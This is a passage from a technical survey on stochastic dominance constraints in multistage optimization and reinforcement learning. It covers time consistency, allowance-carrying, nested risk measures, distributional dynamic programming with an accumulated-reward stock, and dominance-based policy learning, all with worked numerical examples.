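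In two-stage problems, the planner makes one decision before the uncertainty resolves and another, called recourse, afterwards. Lakshmanan and colleagues cite Fábián (2008) and Dentcheva and Martinez (2012) for dominance constraints on the recourse. Suppose a relief agency faces two equally likely scenarios, and its benchmark meets 50 or 100 percent of demand with equal probability. The cheapest plan may be to meet all demand in the scenario with low transport costs and half in the other. If the agency applies the constraint again once it knows the scenario, it must meet 75 percent in either case, because a sure outcome has to match the benchmark's mean. It then delivers less in the cheap scenario and more in the expensive one. *Two-Stage Optimization Problems with Multivariate Stochastic Order Constraints* (Dentcheva and Wolfhagen, 2016) extends the constraint to several second-stage outcomes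 at once and solves the problem with two decomposition methods.

Time stochastic dominance, from Escudero, Garín and colleagues (2016), in *On time stochastic dominance induced by mixed integer-linear recourse*, adds checks along the way. Escudero and Monge (2018), in *On capacity expansion planning under strategic and operational uncertainties*, apply it to investments in infrastructure such as power plants and transit networks. For chosen stages, the modeler sets thresholds for the cost accumulated so far. At each threshold, the model limits three quantities:

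- the cost overrun in any one scenario
- the probability of an overrun, as in first-order dominance
- the expected overrun, as in second-order dominance

These limits control cost peaks in the middle of the horizon, which a constraint on the final total would not do. They guarantee nothing at thresholds the modeler leaves out. The limits on probabilities and expected overruns cover all scenarios at a stage together, so the problem loses the branch-by-branch structure that makes large problems solvable. They also make the decision in one branch depend on scenarios that can no longer occur there, which Escudero and Monge consider a drawback.

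Kopa, Moriggia and Vitali (2023), in *Multistage stochastic dominance*, compare several constraints for a pension fund that can rebalance its portfolio five times after the initial choice, over 20 years. The weakest requires the fund's wealth to dominate the benchmark's at each stage separately. The strictest uses the matching of scenarios to benchmark outcomes described earlier and requires each scenario to keep the same match at every stage, so the fund cannot pair a scenario with one poor benchmark scenario in year 1 and a different poor one in year 10. Unlike the separate constraints, this version guarantees dominance for any weighted sum of the wealth levels across stages with nonnegative weights.

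### Carrying the shortfall allowance forward

A more flexible repair is to track how much shortfall the original constraint still permits. In the coin example, the benchmark allows an average shortfall of 1 below the threshold 2. Tails uses none of this allowance and heads has probability one half, so the average shortfall after heads can be as high as 2. The gamble has an average shortfall of only 1.6, so an agent that knows its remaining allowance can solve the problem again after heads and still choose the gamble. If it learns that the chance of winning is only 0.02, it can switch to the sure 1, which also fits within the allowance.

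Carpentier and colleagues prove that this works for any constraint of the form E[g(X_T)] ≤ b, where X_T is the final state and g is nonnegative. They add a second state Z that starts at b and changes by an amount V_t at each step:

Z_{t+1} = Z_t + V_t, with E[V_t | history] = 0 and g(X_T) ≤ Z_T in every scenario.

The agent chooses V_t for each possible next event. It can move allowance from one branch to another but cannot create any on average, so E[g(X_T)] ≤ E[Z_T] = b. A second-order constraint fits this form, with one allowance for each benchmark outcome y_k. The function is g_k = (y_k − X)₊ and the starting allowance is E[(y_k − Y)₊]. Dominance of the overall outcome is therefore still guaranteed. (If the outcome is a total, the state must also include the reward so far.)

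Carpentier and colleagues tested the method on a dam that sells electricity over 12 periods and must end with at least 10 units of water with probability 0.9. They first set a fixed penalty for missing the final level, which allows ordinary dynamic programming. In 10,000 simulated runs, the dam reached the level 90.3 percent of the time. When they started the same decision rules at time 3 with only 5 units of water, this fell to 83.3 percent. The original requirement still holds, because success in wet years can offset failure in dry ones, but the original penalty is no longer enough to enforce a 90 percent requirement starting from a low reservoir. With the allowance as a second state, one solution covers every combination of water level and required probability. Under this solution, the dam reached the level 90.2 percent of the time from the same low starting point, and revenue fell from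 92.0 to 87.7.

For a dominance constraint, a fixed Lagrange multiplier corresponds to the constraint's implied utility function. An agent that keeps maximizing the expected value of this function has no reason to change its plan, but the function no longer enforces the constraint when the starting point changes.

The main drawback of carrying allowances is the amount of computation required. A benchmark with 22 outcomes needs 21 changing allowances, because the one for the lowest outcome starts at zero and must stay there. A grid with ten values for each changing allowance has 10²¹ combinations. The theorem also assumes that the random events are independent across stages and take finitely many values.

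The allowance can also lead the agent to take more risk after bad luck. With an allowance of 2 on heads, the agent may take any gamble that never pays less than 0, no matter how unlikely the prize is.

### Conditional constraints with a benchmark for each branch

The agent could instead plan from the outset to satisfy a constraint in every branch. This requires a benchmark for each branch, which the benchmark distribution for the whole problem does not determine. The table shows three possible relationships between the coin and the same benchmark, which pays 0 or 2 with equal probability.

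| Benchmark after tails | Benchmark after heads | Options permitted on heads | Best overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | the sure 1 and the gamble | 2 |
| 0 or 2, equally likely | 0 or 2, equally likely | the sure 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2 | neither | – |

The first row gives the same result as moving the whole allowance to heads. The second row describes the agent that resets its constraint, except that the agent now foresees its later choice and plans for the sure 1. In the third row, no plan is possible.

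If a plan satisfies the constraint in every branch, its overall outcome dominates the overall benchmark, because the overall shortfall is the average of the branch shortfalls. A plan can also dominate the overall benchmark without satisfying the constraint in every branch, so poorly chosen conditional benchmarks can rule out good plans. Dentcheva and Yi note that a suitable benchmark is hard to create even for two-stage problems, and harder for problems with many stages.

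If rewards arrive at several stages, requiring each stage's reward to dominate the benchmark's reward at that stage does not guarantee that the total reward dominates the benchmark's total. The total does dominate if each stage's reward dominates the benchmark's given everything that has happened so far, and the benchmark's rewards are independent across stages.

In *Risk-averse sequential decision problems with time-consistent stochastic dominance constraints*, Dentcheva, Ye and Yi (2022) observe that existing comparisons of random sequences usually lead to inconsistent decisions in sequential problems. They construct orders that allow consistent comparisons at any stage and ensure that the optimal policy dominates. They focus on second-order dominance imposed conditionally, derive optimality conditions for a special case, and propose a numerical method. In *Relations between risk-averse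 models in extended two-stage stochastic optimization*, Dentcheva also imposes dominance on the recourse in a time-consistent way and relates the result to models with utility functions and coherent risk measures.

Escudero and Monge propose expected conditional stochastic dominance as an alternative to time stochastic dominance. Each strategic node, where the planner decides on investments, has its own thresholds and limits on overruns, which cover only the operating scenarios at that node. They leave out limits on the probability of an overrun, partly because these would need too many binary variables. They also suggest using the conditional and time constraints together in one model, since the conditional constraint controls operating risk within a node and the time constraint controls risk across the whole plan.

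### Nested risk measures

Another fix is to replace the dominance constraint with a risk measure that the agent calculates backward. The agent evaluates the last stage given each history, applies the measure to those values one stage earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the first stage. According to *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021), every time-consistent risk measure has a nested form of this kind.

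Suppose the agent scores each plan by the average of its worst half of outcomes, where higher is better. On heads, the gamble scores 0 and the sure payment scores 1. Tails scores 2, so the worst half before the toss is heads, and the gamble and the sure payment again score 0 and 1. The agent therefore prefers the sure payment both before and after the toss.

However, unlike dominance, nested measures depend on when the uncertainty resolves. If a single draw determined the gambling plan's payoff, with the same overall probabilities, its worst half would average 0.4 instead of 0. This dependence is hard to avoid. *Risk averse stochastic programming* (Pichler, Liu and Shapiro, 2019) cites a theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer showing that time-consistent measures depending only on the distribution belong to an entropic family with at most one parameter.

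A good nested score also does not guarantee dominance. Suppose a third option is available after heads, paying 2 with probability 0.99 and −0.1 otherwise. Its worst half averages 1.96, which is also the plan's nested score, while the benchmark scores 0. The plan still fails to dominate the benchmark because it can pay less than 0.

A plan that is optimal at the start may not stay optimal. Shapiro and Ugurlu (2016), in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs*, give an example in which an agent minimizing its worst-case cost must buy between 1 and 2 units, at a price of 1 in one branch and 4 in the other. Buying 2 units in the cheap branch costs 2, which does not raise the worst case of 4, so a plan that does this can still be optimal at the start. Once the cheap branch occurs, however, buying 1 unit is better. The same example works for nested CVaR at levels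 below one half. This inconsistency does not arise if the optimal plan is unique or if the risk measure gives some weight to every outcome, as a mix of CVaR and the mean does.

### Whether changing the plan is a mistake

The argument for calling the change of plan irrational is that the agent does worse by its own standard. Before the toss, it foresees that it will take the sure 1 on heads, and it would give up as much as 0.4 of its payoff on tails for a device that forced it to gamble. Even then, the overall outcome would dominate the benchmark in the second order, with a mean of 1.8 instead of 1.5. Pichler and colleagues quote a result by Weller (1978) that supports this view. Under certain assumptions, consistency is equivalent to maximizing expected utility with probabilities updated by Bayes' rule. An agent that reapplies a dominance constraint does not do this, since no fixed utility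 function represents the constraint.

The argument against calling the switch inconsistent is that the constraint applies to a distribution that includes tails before the toss and to one that excludes it after heads. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call the principle that plans should not change "rather vague" because it leaves open which criterion applies at each later stage. Pichler and colleagues therefore define consistency only relative to a stated set of preferences for every stage. The switch also does not produce a dominated outcome. The sure plan has a lower mean, but its outcome is never below 1, so a sufficiently cautious person would prefer it even before the toss.

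The appropriate constraint depends on whom it is meant to protect. An operator that runs the policy thousands of times experiences the overall distribution, so resetting the constraint after each coin toss lowers its average payoff by 0.5 per run in exchange for protection it does not need. Someone who depends on a single run and already knows that the coin landed heads faces an 80 percent chance of getting nothing. The payoff on tails does not compensate that person, so the constraint should have applied to each branch from the start.

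The overall constraint also depends on when the problem begins. An agent that starts after the coin lands heads has to take the sure 1, while one that planned before the toss takes the gamble, even though both face the same options with the same probabilities.

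## Why dominance over total reward resists Bellman recursion

Many reinforcement learning algorithms work backward, using the value of later decisions to choose earlier ones. This works for expected reward because averages have two properties that dominance constraints on the total reward lack. With these constraints, the same method can miss the best policy.

### The Bellman equation

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a problem with many steps. At each step, an agent in state s chooses an action a, receives a reward R, and moves to a next state S′. The probabilities of R and S′ depend only on s and a.

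Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max over a′ of Q(S′, a′)],

where γ is the discount factor. Dynamic programming solves this equation backward from the last step, or by repeated updates if there is no last step.

Past rewards add the same constant to the expected total of every option, so they cannot change which option is best. The best action in one state also does not depend on what would have happened in another, because the overall mean is an average over branches. The agent therefore needs to know only its current state to choose the best action.

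Suppose the first of two steps gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. In that state, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 0 or 3 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher mean, 1.5, so it is the better choice whatever the first reward was. The best expected total is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

### Evaluating a distribution and optimizing over it

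A similar equation holds for whole distributions. If Z(s, a) is the random return from taking action a in state s and then following a fixed policy, then

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γZ(S′, A′),

where A′ is the policy's action in S′. In the example, always gambling gives a total of 0, 1, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and always taking the sure 1 gives 1 or 2.

This distributional Bellman equation can be used to check whether a given policy satisfies a dominance constraint. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so algorithms usually approximate each distribution with N equally likely values. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) show in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that with H steps and rewards in a range of width Δ, the Wasserstein distance between the approximate and true distributions is at most H²Δ/(2N). The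 same bound applies to the error in the expected shortfall at any threshold. For ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.05 with a thousand values. In a test with 70 steps, the actual error was about half the bound.

The approximation can still miss rare disasters. With a thousand values, it leaves out a worst outcome whose probability is below 0.0005. The bound remains valid because a very large possible loss makes Δ very large, but the bound is then too loose to be useful.

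Evaluating a policy only requires computing the reward distribution it produces. An algorithm that searches for the best policy by working backward also has to choose among distributions of future reward before the reward earned up to that point is known.

### A policy that needs to remember the first reward

If the total in the two-step example must dominate a sure 1, then under either order it can never be below 1.

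| After earning 0 | After earning 1 | Totals and probabilities | Mean | Dominates a sure 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sure 1 | sure 1 | 1 (0.5), 2 (0.5) | 1.5 | yes |
| sure 1 | gamble | 1 (0.75), 4 (0.25) | 1.75 | yes |
| gamble | sure 1 | 0 (0.25), 2 (0.5), 3 (0.25) | 1.75 | no |
| gamble | gamble | 0, 1, 3 or 4 (0.25 each) | 2 | no |

The best permitted policy gambles only after earning 1, when the total will be at least 1 even if the gamble pays nothing. But the state at the second step is the same whether the first step paid 0 or 1, so a policy that depends only on the state must gamble with the same probability q in both cases. The total is then 0 with probability q/4, which violates the constraint for any positive q. Such a policy must therefore always take the sure 1, which lowers the mean from 1.75 to 1.5 even though the agent never changes its plan.

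### A partial order has no maximum

The Bellman equation passes the value of the best action back to the previous step, but dominance may not identify a best action. In the example, the sure reward of 1 has the better worst case and the gamble has the higher mean, so neither dominates the other.

In *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Martin, Lyskawinski and colleagues (2020) propose an agent that chooses the action whose return dominates those of all other actions in the second order. If no action does, the agent picks one at random. They designed this rule for actions with equal expected returns, where it selects the least risky one. It does not enforce a constraint on the total reward. In the two-step example, the agent would gamble half the time and have a 1/8 chance of ending up with 0.

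Another approach is to pass back every undominated distribution instead of a single one. Discarding the dominated ones is safe because the operations in the distributional Bellman equation preserve dominance. If one future dominates another, it still does after both receive the same earlier reward or are mixed with the same alternative branch. But the lists of undominated distributions can grow very quickly. If an action leads to four possible states with three undominated distributions each, there are already 3⁴ = 81 combinations to compare.

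### Which objectives dynamic programming can optimize

Ranking distributions by a numerical score always gives a maximum, but choosing the highest-scoring action at each step may not lead to the best policy. Marthe and colleagues study an algorithm that works backward from the last step. In each state, it picks the action whose distribution of future reward has the highest score, then passes that distribution back to the preceding step.

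Their theorem assumes a finite number of steps, no discounting, and a score that is continuous in the Wasserstein distance. Under these assumptions, the only scores for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy in every Markov decision process are the mean and the exponential utilities

(1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)],

along with any score that ranks distributions in the same way as one of these. Negative values of λ represent risk aversion.

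Marthe and colleagues show that the score must have two properties:

- **Translation:** adding the same constant to two distributions does not reverse their ranking.
- **Independence:** as in the axiom of expected utility theory, mixing both with the same third distribution does not reverse their ranking.

Independence and continuity imply that the score ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function. If the ranking must also stay the same when a constant is added to every outcome, the utility function must be linear or exponential.

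The utility functions implied by second-order constraints generally violate translation, meaning that adding the same reward to every option can change their ranking. Take v(t) = t − 2(1 − t)₊, which penalizes totals below 1. With no earlier reward, the sure 1 has utility 1 and the gamble has expected utility 0.5. After a first reward of 1, these values become 2 and 2.5, so the ranking reverses.

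CVaR violates independence. If we score each option by the average of its worst half of outcomes, the sure 1 scores 1 and the gamble scores 0. Now suppose the agent faces this choice only if a coin lands heads, and receives 10 on tails. The worst half is then all the outcomes on heads, so the gamble scores 1.5 while the sure 1 still scores 1.

An exponential utility has both properties, so it cannot represent the best policy in the two-step example. After either first reward, the sure 1 has the higher utility when λ is below about −0.48, and the gamble does when λ is above that value.

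With discounting, even exponential utilities don't allow a Bellman recursion on the state alone, because the discount factor rescales future rewards. An agent can compensate by changing λ at each step, but its policy then depends on time as well as state.

### Adding accumulated reward to the state

The theorem applies to states that leave out past rewards. Bäuerle and Ott added accumulated reward to the state in 2011 in order to optimize CVaR. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extend the idea to many other objectives. They call the added quantity the stock. It starts at a chosen value c₀ and changes after each reward according to

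c_{t+1} = (c_t + r_{t+1})/γ.

Without discounting, the stock is c₀ plus the rewards so far. With discounting, dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. If G_t is the discounted return from step t onward, then

c_t + G_t = (c₀ + G₀)/γᵗ,

so the stock plus the future return is always a rescaled version of c₀ plus the overall return.

The algorithm, distributional value iteration, stores a return distribution for every combination of state and stock. In each round, it does the following for every combination:

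1. For each action, compute the distribution of the return from the stored distributions for the next state and stock.
2. Add the current stock to each of these returns and score the results.
3. Store the return distribution of the action with the highest score.

If the problem has a finite number of steps, the policy is optimal after that many rounds. In a discounted problem with no last step, the error bound shrinks by a factor of γ each round. A version of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating and improving a policy, has similar guarantees.

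These results place conditions on the score. If one set of return distributions scores at least as well as another for every state and stock, it must still do so when the starting state and stock are random. Multiplying two returns by γ must not reverse their ranking. For discounted problems with no last step, the score must also be Lipschitz, meaning it changes at most in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between distributions. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the first two conditions are necessary, but don't know whether the third is. They give an example in which a discontinuous score fails.

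In that example, the agent can at each step either collect 1 and stop, or wait and receive nothing. The score is the probability of a positive return. Waiting one more step never lowers this probability as long as the agent eventually collects, so waiting always ties with collecting. If the algorithm always breaks the tie in favor of waiting, the agent never collects. The multipliers of first-order constraints can contain the same kind of jump, so the guarantee for problems with no last step does not cover them.

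Second-order constraints do better. We can penalize shortfalls below a threshold η by starting the stock at −η and using the score E[x + μ min(x, 0)], where x is the stock plus the future return and μ is the multiplier. This score meets all three conditions. In the two-step example, with η = 1 and μ = 2, an agent that first earns 0 has a stock of −1 and takes the sure 1. If it first earns 1, its stock is 0 and it gambles. The best policy requires these same choices.

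With discounting, a constraint with several thresholds needs a separate stock for each, but any two stocks determine the elapsed time and the accumulated reward, and therefore all the other stocks. So even a benchmark with 22 outcomes adds only two numbers to the state.

### Experiments with a learned stock policy

Ávila Pires and colleagues built a learning agent, DηN, whose neural network takes the stock as an extra input and estimates quantiles of the return. Changing the initial stock gives a trained agent a new target without retraining. In a small grid with positive and negative rewards, the agent was given target returns between −8 and 7 and missed them by 0.15 or less on average. In the video game Pong, it missed targets between −4 and 2 by 0.14 to 0.29 on average, but for a target of 4 it reached only 2.26.

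The agent has to learn what to do at many stock values, including some that it rarely reaches on its own. For Pong, the researchers therefore copied past experience and replaced the recorded stocks with other values, which is valid because the game does not depend on the stock. They could not reproduce their results without this step. They also cut episodes to 25 seconds, because discounting makes a point scored at that time worth about a third of one scored at the start.

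Another grid experiment comes close to imposing a dominance constraint with one threshold. The agent had to finish quickly while keeping its total reward above a floor, and the objective penalized expected shortfall below the floor with a weight of 50 or 500. An optimal agent would behave almost identically under both weights.

| Floor | Steps needed by an optimal policy | Steps taken, weight 50 | Average shortfall, weight 50 | Steps taken, weight 500 | Average shortfall, weight 500 |
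|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | at most 10 | 10.83 | 0.05 | 12.97 | 0.00 |
| 2 | at most 9 | 11.00 | 0.14 | 12.47 | 0.04 |
| 1 | at most 8 | 11.57 | 0.20 | 11.83 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 5 | 5.87 | 0.00 | 12.07 | 0.00 |
| −7 | 3 | 3.40 | 0.00 | 5.97 | 0.00 |

The higher weight nearly eliminated the shortfalls but made the agent too cautious. With a floor of 0, the agent took twice as long as with the lower weight because it first collected reward it did not need. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute this to small errors in the estimated return distributions, which a large weight magnifies. A large penalty can therefore make a learned policy overcautious even when the exact solution would not be.

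### Why the constraint still needs a multiplier

In these experiments, the designer chose the penalty. A score based on the constraint itself, which gives 1 to distributions that dominate the benchmark and 0 to all others, generally fails the condition on random starting states.

Suppose the benchmark's total reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Two plans each earn 2 if a fair coin lands tails, but on heads the first earns 0 and the second earns −10. Given heads, neither plan satisfies the dominance constraint, and given tails, both do. Before the flip, however, the first plan satisfies it because its reward has the same distribution as the benchmark's, while the second plan does not.

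A sure benchmark is an exception, because a plan dominates it only if every branch does. No expected utility can represent the rule that no return may be negative, but Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that dynamic programming with a stock can handle it. The two-step example has this form if the stock starts at −1.

For other benchmarks, an algorithm can search for the right multipliers. It solves the problem for one utility function, compares the resulting shortfalls with the benchmark's, adjusts the multipliers and repeats. CVaR also needs an outer search, but only over one number, the initial stock, while a dominance constraint can need a multiplier for each benchmark outcome.

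Even the right multipliers may not determine the policy. In the two-step example, let the benchmark pay 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. The agent can now sometimes gamble after earning 0, and if it does so with probability q, its expected shortfall below 1 is q/4. The benchmark limits this shortfall to 0.1, so the best q is 0.4, which raises the mean total reward to 1.85. The correct multiplier on the threshold 1 is 1, which makes the agent indifferent between its options after earning 0. If the multiplier is slightly lower, the agent always gambles and violates the constraint, and if it is slightly higher, the agent never gambles and the mean is only 1.75. An algorithm that picks the highest-scoring action will not find q = 0.4 unless it also learns to mix the two policies.

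Ávila Pires and colleagues list constrained problems among their open questions.

### Constraining the reward at each step

Haskell and Jain (2018), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, avoid the difficulty by constraining the distribution of per-step performance instead of total reward. Their agent runs indefinitely and maximizes the average of its reward r(s, a). A second performance measure, z(s, a), which can be the same reward, must have a long-run distribution across steps that dominates the benchmark Y in the second order.

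Let x(s, a) be the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a. If there are finitely many states, actions and benchmark outcomes η_k, the problem is

maximize Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to

- Σₐ x(j, a) = Σ P(j | s, a) x(s, a) for every state j,
- Σ x(s, a) = 1 and x ≥ 0,
- Σ x(s, a)(η_k − z(s, a))₊ ≤ E[(η_k − Y)₊] for every k.

P(j | s, a) is the probability of moving to state j, so the first condition requires the agent to enter each state as often as it leaves it. The whole problem is linear in x. The shortfall (η_k − z(s, a))₊ is a fixed number for each state and action, so it needs no extra variables. With 1,000 states, ten actions per state and 22 benchmark outcomes, the problem has 10,000 variables, and dominance adds only 22 constraints. The resulting policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σ x(s, a′), where the sum runs over all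 actions a′ in that state.

Suppose a machine earns 1 per day when run gently. Running it hard earns 3, but the machine spends the next day in repair and earns 0. The benchmark earns 0 on 20 percent of days and 1 on the rest. If the machine runs hard on a fraction h of days, it is in repair on the same fraction and earns 1 + h per day on average. The constraint at threshold 1 requires h ≤ 0.2. The best policy therefore runs a working machine hard with probability 1/4 each day and earns 1.2 on average.

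The dual linear program looks for a number g, a function h(s) of the state and a utility function u that

minimize g − E[u(Y)]

subject to g + h(s) ≥ r(s, a) + u(z(s, a)) + Σⱼ P(j | s, a) h(j) for every s and a.

Here u is a nondecreasing concave function with bends at the benchmark's outcomes, as in the static theory. At the optimum, the constraint holds with equality for the actions the agent takes, which gives a Bellman equation for the adjusted reward r + u(z), and g is the average of this adjusted reward. The policy also satisfies E[u(z)] = E[u(Y)], where the first average is over its long-run steps.

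For the machine, u(t) = −(1 − t)₊, which subtracts 1 from the earnings of each repair day. Running gently then has an adjusted average of 1, and so does alternating between running hard and repair, since (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The dual value is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, which equals the best average earnings.

For very large problems, Haskell and Jain suggest approximating h and u with a limited set of functions and sampling the dual constraints. With 20 functions in total, about 9,100 samples are enough to ensure with 95 percent confidence that any solution violates at most 5 percent of the constraints, weighted by the sampling distribution. They also formulate a portfolio problem with transaction costs, but give no numerical results.

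### What a per-step constraint misses

The distribution of per-step rewards does not determine the distribution of total reward. Suppose one policy alternates between rewards of 0 and 2, while another flips a fair coin at the start and then receives either 0 at every step or 2 at every step. Under both policies, the reward is 0 half the time and 2 half the time on average, so either both satisfy a per-step constraint or both violate it. Over 100 steps, the first policy always earns 100, while the second earns either 0 or 200.

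The constraint can also be too strict. Rewards that alternate between 0 and 2 fail to dominate a benchmark that guarantees a reward of 1 at each step, even though both total exactly 100 over 100 steps.

Haskell and Jain's discounted version does not fix this, because it adds up the discounted shortfalls of the individual rewards instead of measuring the shortfall of the discounted total. A per-step constraint therefore suits problems in which each step matters separately, such as a network's daily service. It is less suitable when early gains can make up for later losses, or when one bad run would be ruinous.

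In a problem with a fixed last step, the linear program can constrain the total reward if the state includes the time and the reward accumulated so far. The final state then includes the total, and the total's expected shortfall is again linear in the frequencies. In the two-step example with the random benchmark, such a program finds the gambling probability of 0.4 directly. But with 1,000 states, 100 steps and whole-number rewards from 0 to 10, there can be up to 100 million combinations of state, time and accumulated reward, which is one reason to search over policies directly instead.

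## Learning policies that no other policy dominates

A learning agent can also use dominance without a fixed benchmark, by looking for a policy that no other policy dominates. According to *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Epshteyn and DeJong used dominance in 2006 to learn policies in decision processes with incomplete specifications. More recent methods compare either the actions available in each state or whole policies.

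### Choosing the dominant action in each state

Martin and colleagues' agent takes the action that has second-order dominance over all the others, or chooses at random if there is none. It represents each action's estimated return distribution by N equally likely values, called particles, and compares actions by applying the sorted-sum test to their particles. Unlike an agent that maximizes CVaR, it does not need a risk level, because the test covers every level.

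Since a dominating action cannot have a lower mean, the rule matters mainly when means are equal. If one action always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability, an agent that maximizes the mean is indifferent between them, while this agent chooses the first.

Martin and colleagues describe the random choice in two ways. In a figure caption, the agent chooses among the competing actions, as in the two-step example above. In the main text, it chooses among the greedy actions, normally those with the highest mean, and the agent in the example would then always gamble.

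Even the greedy version can pick a dominated action. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 or 3 with equal probability, B gives 0 or 4 with equal probability, and C always gives 1.5. A dominates B but not C, because C's worst outcome is better than A's. Since no action dominates both of the others, the agent picks A or B at random. It could avoid this mistake by comparing only the actions that tie for the highest mean.

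If every state has an action that dominates all the others, choosing those actions gives a policy that dominates every other policy. Otherwise, comparing actions state by state can miss dominance between policies. Suppose a coin toss determines which choice the agent faces:

- On heads, it can take a sure 4 or a gamble that pays 0 or 9 with equal probability.
- On tails, it can take a sure 2 or a gamble that pays 1 or 4 with equal probability.

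Neither option dominates the other in either state, because the gamble has a higher mean but a lower worst outcome. An agent that chooses at random among all the actions might gamble on heads and play safe on tails, which gives 0, 2, 2 or 9 with equal probability. Playing safe on heads and gambling on tails gives 1, 4, 4 or 4. Both plans have a mean of 3.25, and the second dominates the first, but the agent can discover this only by comparing whole plans.

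### Estimating the distributions

The agent needs accurate estimates of returns to compare actions correctly. Martin and colleagues cite a theorem by Fishburn (1980), which implies that a dominating return has either a higher mean or the same mean and a second moment (the average squared outcome) that is no larger. Errors in estimating these moments can therefore hide or reverse a dominance relation. In the example with the sure 1, if the agent estimates the gamble's good outcome as 2.02 instead of 2, the gamble's estimated mean is 1.01. The sure payment then no longer appears to dominate the gamble, and an agent with the greedy fallback gambles. Martin and colleagues note that ties are common when comparisons use limited precision or a tolerance.

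Accurate moments are necessary but not sufficient to establish dominance. For example, equally likely outcomes of 0, 5, 5 and 6 have the same mean as 1, 1, 7 and 7 and a smaller second moment. The first set still does not dominate the second, because its worst outcome is lower.

To estimate both moments, the method uses a Wasserstein gradient flow. This is a path along which a distribution changes so as to reduce an energy quickly relative to how far its probability has to move. The energy combines the error in the Bellman equation with an entropy term. The method measures movement with a Wasserstein distance based on squared differences, and convergence in this distance implies convergence of the first two moments. An update has three steps:

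1. The agent takes an action and observes the reward r and the next state.
2. It finds the action with the highest mean in the next state and turns each of that action's particles z′ᵢ into a target r + γz′ᵢ.
3. It moves the particles of the action it took toward these targets, with a penalty for moving them far from their previous positions.

Martin and colleagues prove that the energy decreases along the flow. They also prove that a distribution solving the Bellman equation stays unchanged once the entropy term vanishes. The second result does not show that the full algorithm reaches such a distribution, because the algorithm's targets change during learning.

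The published update also appears to lose the randomness in rewards. Suppose an action ends the run and gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. In each update, all the particles have the same target, either 0 or 2, so they move closer together. After many updates they are nearly equal, and the agent treats a risky reward as almost certain. Using returns from many complete runs as targets avoids this problem, and Martin and colleagues did so in one of their tests.

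### Tests of the action rule

The gradient flow was no more accurate than quantile regression, a standard method for learning return distributions. Over 100 trials on a mixture of five normal distributions, the two methods' errors in estimating the moments did not differ statistically significantly. They also reached similar average returns on three common control tasks: driving a car up a hill, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The action rule can therefore use existing estimation methods.

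Martin and colleagues tested the rule itself on a grid with a cliff. Paths along the top and bottom rows had the same expected return, but the rewards on the bottom row varied slightly around −1. They represented each return distribution with 16 particles. Over 50 trials, the agent with the dominance rule took the top path on average, while an agent that maximized mean return with some random exploration took the bottom path. The dominance rule also led to significantly fewer falls during training than a rule based on CVaR.

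This experiment used dominance only to gather data. The policy learned from that data maximizes the mean, as step 2 of the update shows, so the rule can make training safer but does not make the learned policy's objective more risk-averse.

### Searching for a policy that dominates the current one

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectations*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2024, compare the outcomes of whole policies. For second-order dominance, they use the largest gap between two expected shortfalls:

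Ω(X, Y) = max over η in [a, b] of [S_X(η) − S_Y(η)].

If Ω(X, Y) is zero or less, X dominates Y at every threshold from a to b. If it is −0.1, X's expected shortfall is at least 0.1 smaller than Y's at each of these thresholds. For other orders, the definition uses the corresponding integrated distribution functions. Because Ω is a number for any pair of outcomes, an algorithm can try to reduce it even when neither dominates the other.

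The algorithm repeatedly looks for a policy that dominates the current one by a margin:

1. Make a copy of the current policy as a candidate.
2. Sample N returns from each policy and find the threshold at which the candidate's shortfall is largest relative to the current policy's.
3. Change the candidate to reduce its shortfall at that threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sampled Ω is at most −ε/2, then make the candidate the current policy and return to step 1.
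5. If the candidate does not reach this margin within a set number of iterations, stop and return the current policy.

In reinforcement learning, step 3 makes sampled runs less likely in proportion to their shortfall below the chosen threshold.

The choice of a and b can determine the result. In the running example of a safe and a risky asset, if the thresholds run from 0.5 to 3, no share in the risky asset dominates another. The algorithm then returns whatever share it started with, even if that puts everything in the risky asset. If the thresholds run only from 0.8 to 1.5 and ε is small, the algorithm reduces the share from 1 to about 0.25, and the mean falls from 1.5 to 1.125. The mean can fall because payoffs above 1.5, such as 3, count only as 1.5 in the comparison.

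The lower limit a matters for the same reason as in uniform dominance. If the current policy's expected shortfall at a is less than ε/2, no candidate can improve on it by the required margin at that threshold. So if a is at or below the current policy's worst outcome, the algorithm stops immediately, even if another policy dominates the current one.

### Whether the convergence theorem covers policies

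For second-order dominance, Cen and colleagues prove that the algorithm can start anywhere and, with high probability, find a decision θ* such that

Ω(X_θ, X_θ*) ≥ −ε for every available decision θ.

Then no alternative has an expected shortfall smaller by more than ε at every threshold. The theorem holds when outcomes are concave in the decision and gradients and shortfalls are bounded.

The proof first bounds how many times the current decision can change. Each change reduces the shortfall by at least ε/4 at every threshold, after allowing for sampling error. If shortfalls never exceed C, the decision can change at most 4C/ε times. When many changes remain, much better decisions must exist, so the algorithm needs few iterations to find the next decision.

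As a result, the number of iterations grows roughly as 1/ε², as it does for standard methods on non-smooth convex problems. Each iteration also needs about 1/ε² samples, so halving ε can require about 16 times as many samples in total.

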